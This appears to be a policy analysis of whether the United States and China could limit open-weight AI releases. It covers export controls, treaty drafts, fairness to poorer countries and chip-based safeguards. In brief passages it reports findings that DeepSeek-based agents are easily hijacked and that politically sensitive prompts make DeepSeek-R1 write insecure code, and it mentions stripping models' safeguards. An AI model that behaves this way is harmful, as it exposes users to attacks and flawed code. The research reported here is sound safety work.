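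The department's main reasons apply to DeepSeek's app and online service. It warned that the service collects personal information, stores data on servers in China and could give the Chinese authorities what federal employees type. An agency that ran downloaded weights on its own servers would avoid that risk. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department also said the models might contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

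The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes tests that provide better evidence against the weights. The security company CrowdStrike found that mentioning a politically sensitive subject, such as Tibet, made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were, on average, 12 times as easy to hijack as agents built on two closed American models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study, so openness was not the cause. These results support caution about using DeepSeek, but not a general limit on open release.

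In November, officials discussed a gentler measure that would require American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that it was meant to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. The measure may also embarrass the government, since one of its own websites used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

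### Why China publishes its models

Chinese companies publish their models partly because they have fewer chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that open release helps make up for the shortage, because developers around the world improve the models for free. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to a model once they have its weights.

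Another reason is trust. A Zhipu executive said his company had to publish its weights to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". Chinese officials have a similar concern about closed foreign models, whose providers could cut off access at any time. A ministry or bank that holds the weights can run the model offline, even on classified data.

The Chinese government also uses open models in its diplomacy. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, but no Western ones. President Xi has promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes WAICO as part of China's effort to lead in writing international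 AI rules. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that receive open models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

It is less clear how firmly China has committed itself to openness. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Xi as encouraging open source without conditions. But Alex He (2026), in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, points out that neither Xi's speech at the July conference nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models. China could therefore restrict open release without breaking a formal promise, though doing so in a deal with Washington would be embarrassing soon after offering developing countries wider access to AI.

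Some Chinese companies also withhold model weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue.

### China's first steps towards rules on release

Chinese regulators already have some power over websites that host open models. According to the newsletter China Policy, the internet regulator can penalise hosts that fail to verify users' identities or to promptly remove problematic models. These rules apply after publication and do not cover copies on foreign sites. China's standards body has also started drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

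Some Chinese scholars want controls before publication. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source AI into three tiers:

- developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file information with regulators;
- developers of strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls;
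- developers of core technology that affects national security would normally have to keep it closed.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and models whose published parameters someone could use to find security flaws. These criteria are close to the capability threshold that a treaty against misuse would need, although neither scholar's proposal is law. Cheung and Wang think the idea of tiers is gaining support, partly because a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained it to a general audience in July.

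In June and early July, China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, according to Business Standard's *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models. The draft export controls on models and expertise followed in October.

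The ministry seems to want to keep valuable technology in China, and misuse is at most one of its concerns. But its controls could restrict open release much as controls aimed at misuse would. A company can't publish weights only within China, because a single user could upload them to a foreign site. A strict rule against sending a model abroad would therefore stop its developer from publishing the weights.

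Alex He expects Chinese companies to have stronger reasons to protect their weights as they approach the American frontier. Even without a treaty, China might then stop releasing its best models openly, though it could reverse that decision at any time. A Zhipu engineer, by contrast, told Cheung and Wang that publication matters little because few people have the computing power to use such models in ways that threaten China. That may be true of a large attack on the Chinese state, but it is less convincing about crime, given GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox.

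Nearly every specific restriction that officials or scholars in either country have adopted or discussed would fall on Chinese models:

| Measure | Whose models | What it would do | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American testing scheme | American closed models | Let the government test them before release | Voluntary |
| DeepSeek order | Chinese | Stop civilian agencies from buying or using them | In force |
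| Bans on particular models | Chinese | Restrict them in the United States | Reported preference |
| Disclosure by American companies | Chinese | Discourage businesses from using them | Under discussion |
| Chinese export controls | Chinese | Restrict transfers of models and expertise abroad | Draft |
| Chen Bing's three tiers | Chinese | Keep the most sensitive models closed | Scholar's proposal |

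### What the companies want

In July 2026, many large technology companies backed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The Decoder points out that most of the supporters had a business interest in open models. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them through their cloud services. Many supporters also wanted to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI.

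The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Both companies face cheaper Chinese competitors. OpenAI's positions would be consistent if it wanted the government to keep Chinese models out while leaving American developers free to publish, which would also suit its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Such a rule would apply to Anthropic's own products, but a ban on publishing weights would do little harm to a company that sells closed models.

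Meta and Nvidia want more American open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower barriers so that American open models can compete with Chinese ones. Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models and sells the chips that many people use to run other developers' models.

The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, suggests granting this protection on the condition that any laboratory using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

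This proposal would increase diffusion overall, since its purpose is to replace Chinese open models with American ones. But it would also treat some models as too dangerous to publish. A participating laboratory would have to pass a test before each scheduled release, which the government's August framework doesn't require. If the tests were good, they could become the American commitment in an agreement with China on misuse. But the release schedule would make such an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese officials would be reluctant to restrict their companies while American companies were trying to take those companies' users.

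### The case for starting with open weights

Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that the safety of open models is an unusually good subject for American-Chinese cooperation. Anyone can download a published model and test it, so neither government has to trust the other's account. Both countries also want open models to succeed, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against these models.

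The United States and China already do some testing of open models. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a leading think tank with links to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper suggest beginning with a technical working group that meets regularly. The group could later develop shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps agree on dangerous abilities that neither country would allow.

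The argument about verification is strong, but it works best after the weights are published. If Chinese testers downloaded an American model and found that it gave useful instructions for growing a pathogen, they would have proof that the United States had broken the standard, but neither government could recall the weights. Testing the model before release would need access to private weights, which requires some of the trust that Loke and Casper hope to do without.

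As a possible compromise, each government could test its own companies' models before release, using an agreed set of tests. The other government could repeat the tests once the weights were public, so a government that had passed a dangerous model would risk exposure within days. This wouldn't undo the release, but it might deter cheating. It would be less effective against honest mistakes, since both countries would be using the same tests and could miss the same dangerous ability.

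Loke and Casper acknowledge that either government could use safety standards against the other. American officials might, for instance, set a standard designed to fail the best Chinese models. This danger has grown since June, because American officials now combine security concerns with accusations of theft and efforts to win back business from Chinese companies.

### What the two governments have agreed

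After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are about preventing superintelligence.) The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each government would tell the other.

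Soon afterwards, the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to a statement by China's Commerce Ministry that Global Times (2026) reported in November. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the announced agenda comes to open release. Sharing testing methods would make it easier for governments to agree on a threshold later, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to withhold a model.

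Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account included a general promise of more cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

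None of the published accounts mentions a limit on open weights. When Bessent described the military agreement in an interview, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An agreement to stop releasing those models did not come up. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

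### What each government would want in return

A limit on open release would hurt China more at first, because it would restrict the leading Chinese developers well before it affected American ones.

China would probably want something in exchange, most likely chips. In July, Chinese participants told Asia Society researchers that export controls and American blacklists were now their main grievance (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). The sign of goodwill they most often asked for was the removal of Chinese companies from those lists. The United States has instead been tightening its restrictions. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.

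Trading chips for limits on release could make sense in an agreement against misuse. American officials would give Chinese companies more computing power, and in return those companies would keep their most dangerous models on servers where they could screen users. In an agreement against superintelligence, the same trade would defeat the purpose, because more chips would let Chinese companies train more powerful models. The United States could offer chips only if inspectors monitored how the companies used them.

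China also has reason to object to an agreement that restricts only open models. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were particularly worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws and exploit them against China. A ban on open release would let the United States keep such closed models. China could build its own, but it has less computing power and would expect to remain behind. It might ask for limits on how governments use closed models, or for early warning to its defenders about the flaws those models find.

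The United States would lose fewer open models of its own than China would, but many American businesses would lose access to future Chinese ones. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, and Amazon began offering GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers that month. American businesses that use Chinese models would have good reason to oppose a treaty, as would the companies that signed the July letter.

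The United States and China would probably find it easiest to agree on a narrow limit on models that help people make biological weapons. Huang Li's proposed list would keep such models closed, and a serious risk evaluation under the Manhattan Institute's plan should do so too. Neither government gains much from letting terrorists download such models, and most open models could stay available. A cyber threshold would be harder to agree on, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, and both governments have uses for it. The MIRI draft's training cap would restrict far more than either limit, and neither government has proposed anything like it.

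## Would the limits deepen the charge of technological exclusion?

Banning only open release would strengthen the charge of technological exclusion, because American and Chinese companies could keep building stronger models while everyone else lost the chance to download them. A general halt on training would be fairer, since it would stop those companies too. But under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would keep the best existing models and run the agreement, and members would deny AI chips to states that did not join.

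Poorer countries complained of technological exclusion before anyone drafted these treaties. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, joined China in rejecting technological monopolies that hold back poorer states. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source systems and argued that governing AI includes giving everyone access to it, especially in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Neither statement was about a treaty limiting open weights. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, from an Indian newspaper, is more relevant. It values open models because they end reliance on a single supplier that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight".

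As an objection to limits on release, the charge has four steps:

1. Most countries cannot train frontier models.
2. Open weights are their main way to hold AI that they control themselves.
3. A limit on open release would take this away.
4. The countries that write the limit would keep what they have.

### Who can train a frontier model?

Very few countries have the computing power to train large AI models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions (groups of data centres where customers can rent computers). Only 39 countries host such a region, and 30 of those offer GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run large models. The United States and China together host 49 regions with GPUs, while all other countries have 52. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training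 the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South", and the rest a "Compute Desert".

This count leaves out private clusters and university supercomputers, so some countries in the Desert have more chips than it shows. But it also counts chips by location, and a foreign company may own a country's only GPU region.

Gomes argues that the falling cost of running models doesn't show that the divide is temporary. Running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024, but he says these savings came from running finished models. A country that can cheaply run someone else's model still can't train one suited to its own languages and laws.

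Some smaller countries can train useful models that are well short of the frontier. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation, so the MIRI draft would have banned it.

On the other hand, the draft's cap would bring the largest legal training run within reach of many more countries. About 1,000 H100 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost around $31 million, which Brazil or Indonesia could easily afford. Either country would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, as would American and Chinese companies.

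### How much do other countries rely on open weights?

Many national AI projects begin with a model someone else has published. Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the Japanese government, came out in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The Japanese laboratory Abeja used Alibaba's Qwen for another government-funded model, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also based on Qwen.

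European projects have relied more on the French company Mistral. The newsletter *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects that used Mistral's models for all or part of their work, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

The main supplier of open-weight models has changed quickly. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) reports that American companies' models once made up well over half of open-weight downloads from Hugging Face, but Chinese models have gained rapidly since early 2025. A country that relies on open weights therefore has some choice of supplier, though the strongest open-weight models are now nearly all Chinese.

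The projects in Japan, Singapore and Denmark are good evidence that countries without frontier developers rely on open weights, but weaker evidence about the poorer countries Gomes has in mind, because all three are rich. India is a better example. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and now face uncertainty about future releases.

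Holding the weights gives a country two kinds of control that API access does not. No one else can switch the model off or keep a record of what users ask it. The Atlantic Council recounts that in January 2026 an American judge ordered OpenAI to give twenty million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could hand them over because it had stored them on its servers. A foreign ministry that ran an open model on its own machines would not face that risk.

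But weights give this control only to those with suitable hardware. A country in the Compute Desert that wanted to run Kimi K3 would need to buy at least 64 AI chips or rent them abroad. If it rented them, the foreign cloud company could cut it off much as an API provider could. Small models that run on ordinary servers and laptops therefore matter most for the poorest countries.

### What would a limit take away?

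A limit on release would leave these countries with every model they had already downloaded. They could also keep adapting those models. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so the MIRI draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training would allow

10²³ / (6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹

tokens, or 450 billion. A government could train the model on a tenth of that, 45 billion tokens, without asking anyone. This is plenty of text for teaching a model a national language, and for many languages it is more than anyone has collected.

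They would lose the next generation of models. How much this matters depends on the rule. If negotiators barred only models that help people make biological weapons, a ministry that wanted a model for translation or tax records would lose very little. If they barred every model stronger than today's best open one, the same ministry would fall further behind each year.

Countries that rely on Chinese weights may lose access to new ones even without a treaty. In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials discussed options that went as far as barring the public release of the most advanced models, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The draft export controls followed on October 16. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights? Implications for AI Sovereignty*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS treats them as a sign that China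 may be moving away from its longtime support for open-weight models.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a frontier model. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or placed in the top ten of a leaderboard. The leaderboard could rank models by how many people use them, so a model might need a licence because so many people abroad had come to depend on it.

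The draft would also ban exports of some AI systems, including those very good at writing and running malicious code. It exempts open-source technology already in the public domain, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Colville thinks it is unclear whether these licences would be mere paperwork or a new form of control. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that China has recently used the same export list for industries in which other countries depend on China, such as rare earths.

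The draft does not restrict API access, so foreign customers could still rent Chinese AI, but they could no longer hold the models themselves. The charge of exclusion concerns that loss. A treaty should be compared with national export controls rather than with an endless supply of free weights, and it could leave other countries better off than those controls would if it guaranteed them something in return.

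### What would the leading countries keep?

Defenders of a treaty can reply that it would bind the leading countries too. This is a good reply for a general halt, under which neither OpenAI nor anyone else could train a successor to OpenAI's best model. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their own plan.

The reply fails if an agreement bans only open-weight release. A company that sells closed models could carry on as before and would probably gain customers from its open competitors.

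A rough calculation shows the difference. At the growth rate implied by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, equivalent to 15 times as much training computation each year, an open model three months behind the best closed one has the equivalent of about half its training computation. Suppose that all companies stop releasing new open models, but closed ones continue to improve at the same rate:

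| Closed models' advantage over the best open model | At signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open release alone | 2x | 30x | 450x |
| Halt on training and on research into better methods | 2x | 2x | 2x |

These figures assume that everyone obeys and that progress doesn't slow down. They also don't measure how useful the extra capability is. A model trained with 450 times the computation won't be 450 times better at diagnosing malaria. Still, banning only release would turn a lag of a few months into a growing gap, while a halt would stop the gap from growing.

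A halt would also preserve the existing gap. Colville estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times what the MIRI draft would allow for a new model. OpenAI could keep selling access to Astra, and the American government could keep using it, while a country that started later could not legally train anything on that scale. Publishing the existing closed models would be the obvious way to make this fairer, but it would also do the most damage to the halt.

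### The nuclear comparison

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gives five countries special status because they tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one. In exchange, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for that use. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

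India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1998, a few months after India tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, published an essay in Foreign Affairs called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He objected that the treaty let five countries rely on nuclear weapons for their security while requiring everyone else to do without them. The members had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so the division looked permanent. Singh wanted either all countries to disarm or all countries to have the same right to security.

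Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's. Their draft is fairer than the NPT in one important respect, because no country gets a right to build superintelligence. The United States would have to stop large training runs on the first day, whereas the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate and still have their weapons more than fifty years later. A ban on release alone would be much closer to Singh's description, because two countries would keep building the most powerful models while telling the others that such models were too dangerous for them to hold.

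The MIRI draft has weaker provisions for sharing the benefits. Its preamble includes the aim of preserving access to AI's benefits, and its articles encourage applied research such as drug discovery, but it has no equivalent to the commitment to exchange equipment and knowledge in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the draft's Article XIII, members get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, so Kenya could join and obey every rule but still have no claim to use Astra.

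Even a written promise to share AI for peaceful uses might not be enough. Countries with advanced nuclear industries have long been reluctant to sell uranium enrichment equipment, because it can also produce material for a bomb, and Iran has argued for years that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entitles it to enrich its own uranium. The problem would be worse for AI, because people can use the same weights of a general-purpose model for both peaceful and dangerous work.

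### What happens to states that stay outside

Article I of the MIRI draft denies non-parties the right to operate AI chips and chip factories without supervision if these could lead to superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could sell them other advanced chips only if the agreement's technical body authorised the sale. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the main processors in modern phones. The article does not specify whether the rule on advanced chips would cover finished phones and laptops.

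Non-parties could still rent AI chips in member states, under monitoring. But in their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also cut off this access, along with API access to AI models. The United States already does something similar to China through the November 16 rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips, which Michelle Nie Duncan describes for CNAS (2026).

If Kenya refused to join and members adopted all these measures, a Nairobi hospital whose AI chips wore out could not replace them, rent others or use a foreign model online. It could still use the open-weight models it had already downloaded, for as long as it had machines to run them on.

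Cutting off a non-party's chip supply has a clear safety purpose, because nobody could inspect how it used the chips. The safety case for cutting off API access is weaker, because the company that runs a model can monitor its customers and stop serving those it distrusts, though it might still worry about distillation. Cutting off most users in a non-party would mainly put pressure on their government to join.

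Scher and colleagues describe being able to own chips without provoking a response from other states as an incentive to join, and mention economic sanctions for governments that this does not persuade. If a non-party tried to build superintelligence, members could impose visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

Joining would place little burden on most poor countries. Any state may join, whereas the NPT's list of nuclear powers is closed. Few poor countries have many clusters larger than sixteen H100s for inspectors to monitor, and the members of the Executive Council would pay for the agreement's regular budget. Member countries could normally buy AI chips. Poor countries could still object that their consent was not free, since a government that must join to keep its hospitals supplied has little choice.

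The pressure would also be greater on some countries than on others. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, a group of supplier countries began restricting nuclear exports. In 2008 they exempted India from their main rule, although it still had not joined the NPT. India was a large market and a useful partner for the United States. A small country outside an AI agreement could not expect the same treatment.

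### Dependence on the supplier

Some critics of open weights reply that they create dependence too. An article in Lawfare compares them with the telephone network that a Chinese company built in Ethiopia some twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on the network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. On this view, free weights help a supplier win customers, who then need its other products to use the weights well. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports a similar warning that the Global South could come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would merely swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

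The comparison with telephone networks is partly right. A country that builds on Qwen depends on Alibaba for the next version, and the current one may contain hidden flaws or political bias. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the World AI Cooperation Organization could ration Chinese AI as well as spread it.

But a supplier can't take back a model that users have already downloaded. Rakuten could keep using its copy of DeepSeek-V3 if DeepSeek closed, while a telephone company needs its equipment supplier for spare parts and repairs. Software written for one open model can also often run on another with modest changes.

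More importantly, this reply does little to support a limit on release. A country that worries about depending on China needs more suppliers of open models, and a ban would leave it with none. It would also depend more heavily on the supplier of a closed model, who can cut off access at any moment.

### Who would suffer from misuse?

The third reply is that poor countries need protection from misuse as much as rich ones do, and perhaps more. In 2022, Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its government's computers with ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. A country with few security specialists takes longer to recover from such an attack. An engineered virus would cross borders, and the countries with the fewest hospitals and the least vaccine would probably have the most deaths.

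This is a strong argument for limiting the most dangerous models, though it rests mostly on general vulnerability. Data on how AI-assisted crime is distributed between rich and poor countries would make it more convincing.

Withholding a model does not necessarily protect everyone equally. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, people in Costa Rica benefited if the defenders repaired software that Costa Ricans also use, such as a common web browser. They benefited much less if the flaws were in a tax system that only their government runs, since nobody was using Mythos to check it. A treaty that withholds a model to protect everyone should therefore offer defenders in poorer countries a way to use it.

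The harms are also a reason to keep the rule narrow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a careful assessment of each model's risks determines how openly its developer may release it. If assessors judged those risks well, a country that mainly needed models for schools and farms would lose access to few of them.

### Guaranteed API access

A treaty could give every member a right to use the strongest closed models through an API. This would be fairly safe, because the companies providing the models would still hold the weights and could refuse dangerous requests. They would need to check who their customers were, especially if broad access made distillation easier.

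The guarantee might not be credible. The American order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted only 18 days, but another article in Lawfare argues that it will be hard to regain the trust of users abroad. The Japanese laboratory Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers around the world to use open weights. The policy expert Saif Khan, quoted in Axios, expects much of the world to move towards Chinese open models, at least at the margin.

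The US government has a programme it could use to deliver on such a promise. In April 2026, the Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups and seek federal support for selling complete packages of AI technology abroad. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the programme's success may depend on satisfying foreign governments' demand for control over their own AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes that demand as a once-niche concern that is now a widely shared priority.

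A credible guarantee of API access would need at least two suppliers from different countries, so that no single government could cut a customer off. It would also need a rule that only an international body may suspend a member's access and, for sensitive work, servers in the customer's own country. These measures would bring API access closer to holding the weights, though the customer still couldn't modify the model freely. Guaranteed access suits a general halt best, because it would let countries share the use of existing closed models without letting anyone train them further.

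### Release after a fixed delay

A fixed delay would let every country have the weights eventually, and the extra wait could be short. Under a six-month rule, open-weight models would lag closed ones by at least six months, compared with about two to six months now. A government that wants a model to run for years would lose little from the longer wait.

The more serious problem is that a delay only permits developers to publish, and they may not want to. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. If China also tightened its export controls, there might be nothing to download when the waiting period ended. The institute's plan would give American laboratories antitrust protection only if they promised scheduled releases. A treaty could similarly require any company that sold a closed model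 to publish a comparable one later, if that model passed a risk evaluation.

For cyber risks, the end of the delay would be the most dangerous time for poorer countries, because their agencies tend to install patches late. Negotiators could borrow Commey's idea of tying release to milestones and include the patching of systems in poorer countries as one of them. The delay would then last longer, but wealthy countries would have a reason to pay for the patching. For biological risks, a delay of a few months wouldn't make release safe, so some models would have to stay private. A treaty against superintelligence couldn't use this remedy, since it is meant to prevent the stronger models from existing.

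### A vote for states without frontier developers

Scher and colleagues describe the two-member Executive Council in their MIRI proposal as an imitation of "the NPT's Board of Governors", but it copies little of that board's structure. The board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the treaty. It has 35 members, with seats for every region of the world, and can make most decisions by a simple majority.

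Adding members to a council that needs consensus would make it less safe, because each new member could block an inspection. Majority voting would avoid that but would let other countries outvote the United States and China, which neither would accept.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a better model. Its fund for developing countries has a committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from others. When they can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so neither group can overrule the other. Developing countries also had extra years to comply, and eventually every country joined.

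An AI agreement could use a double majority of this kind for questions about access, such as who may buy chips, when a delayed model comes out and whether to cut off a non-party. The smaller council could keep control of inspections and emergency changes to the thresholds. This would weaken safety only a little, since no country could use its vote to hide a training run. The double majority would also let other countries block the two largest powers from adding a ban on open release. Supporters of such a ban would see that as a drawback, but a ban that most of the world had voted for would be much harder to call technological apartheid.

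### Safeguards in the chips

Gomes would let weights circulate freely and put the controls in the hardware that runs them. Through a process called attestation, a chip could produce a signed record of its work, which inspectors could check remotely. Chips without such a record could do only a limited amount of computation. Other chips might not work outside a permitted country. Sealed areas within the chip, called trusted execution environments, would hide the user's data even from the machine's owner. An international body would oversee the system, in a role similar to the IAEA's.

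He doesn't claim that chips could do all of this alone. His paper lists five threats, from stripped safeguards to smuggling, and divides the work of countering each among hardware, software, institutions and legal liability.

In principle this is the fairest of the four remedies, because a country could hold a model and run it privately. It works best against large training runs, which need many chips for a long time, and badly against small changes such as removing a model's safeguards. Removing them takes so little computation that a limit low enough to catch it would also stop most ordinary uses. Gomes also values open weights because countries without GPUs can run small models on conventional servers. Those servers would have none of the new safeguards, so the system would be weakest where open models help poor countries most.

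Chip controls that could withstand a capable government aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to design them, and think adding them to existing chips might take another one to two years. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties are unsolved problems.

Chip controls could even make exclusion worse if the wrong people operated them. Article VII of the MIRI draft would allow a remote switch for the Executive Council to disable chips when it cannot verify how they are being used. The United States and China could then jointly turn off a data centre in Brazil, including any open-weight models running there. Under Gomes's plan, the international body would need firm rules about who may use such a switch, and countries like Brazil would need a vote on those rules.
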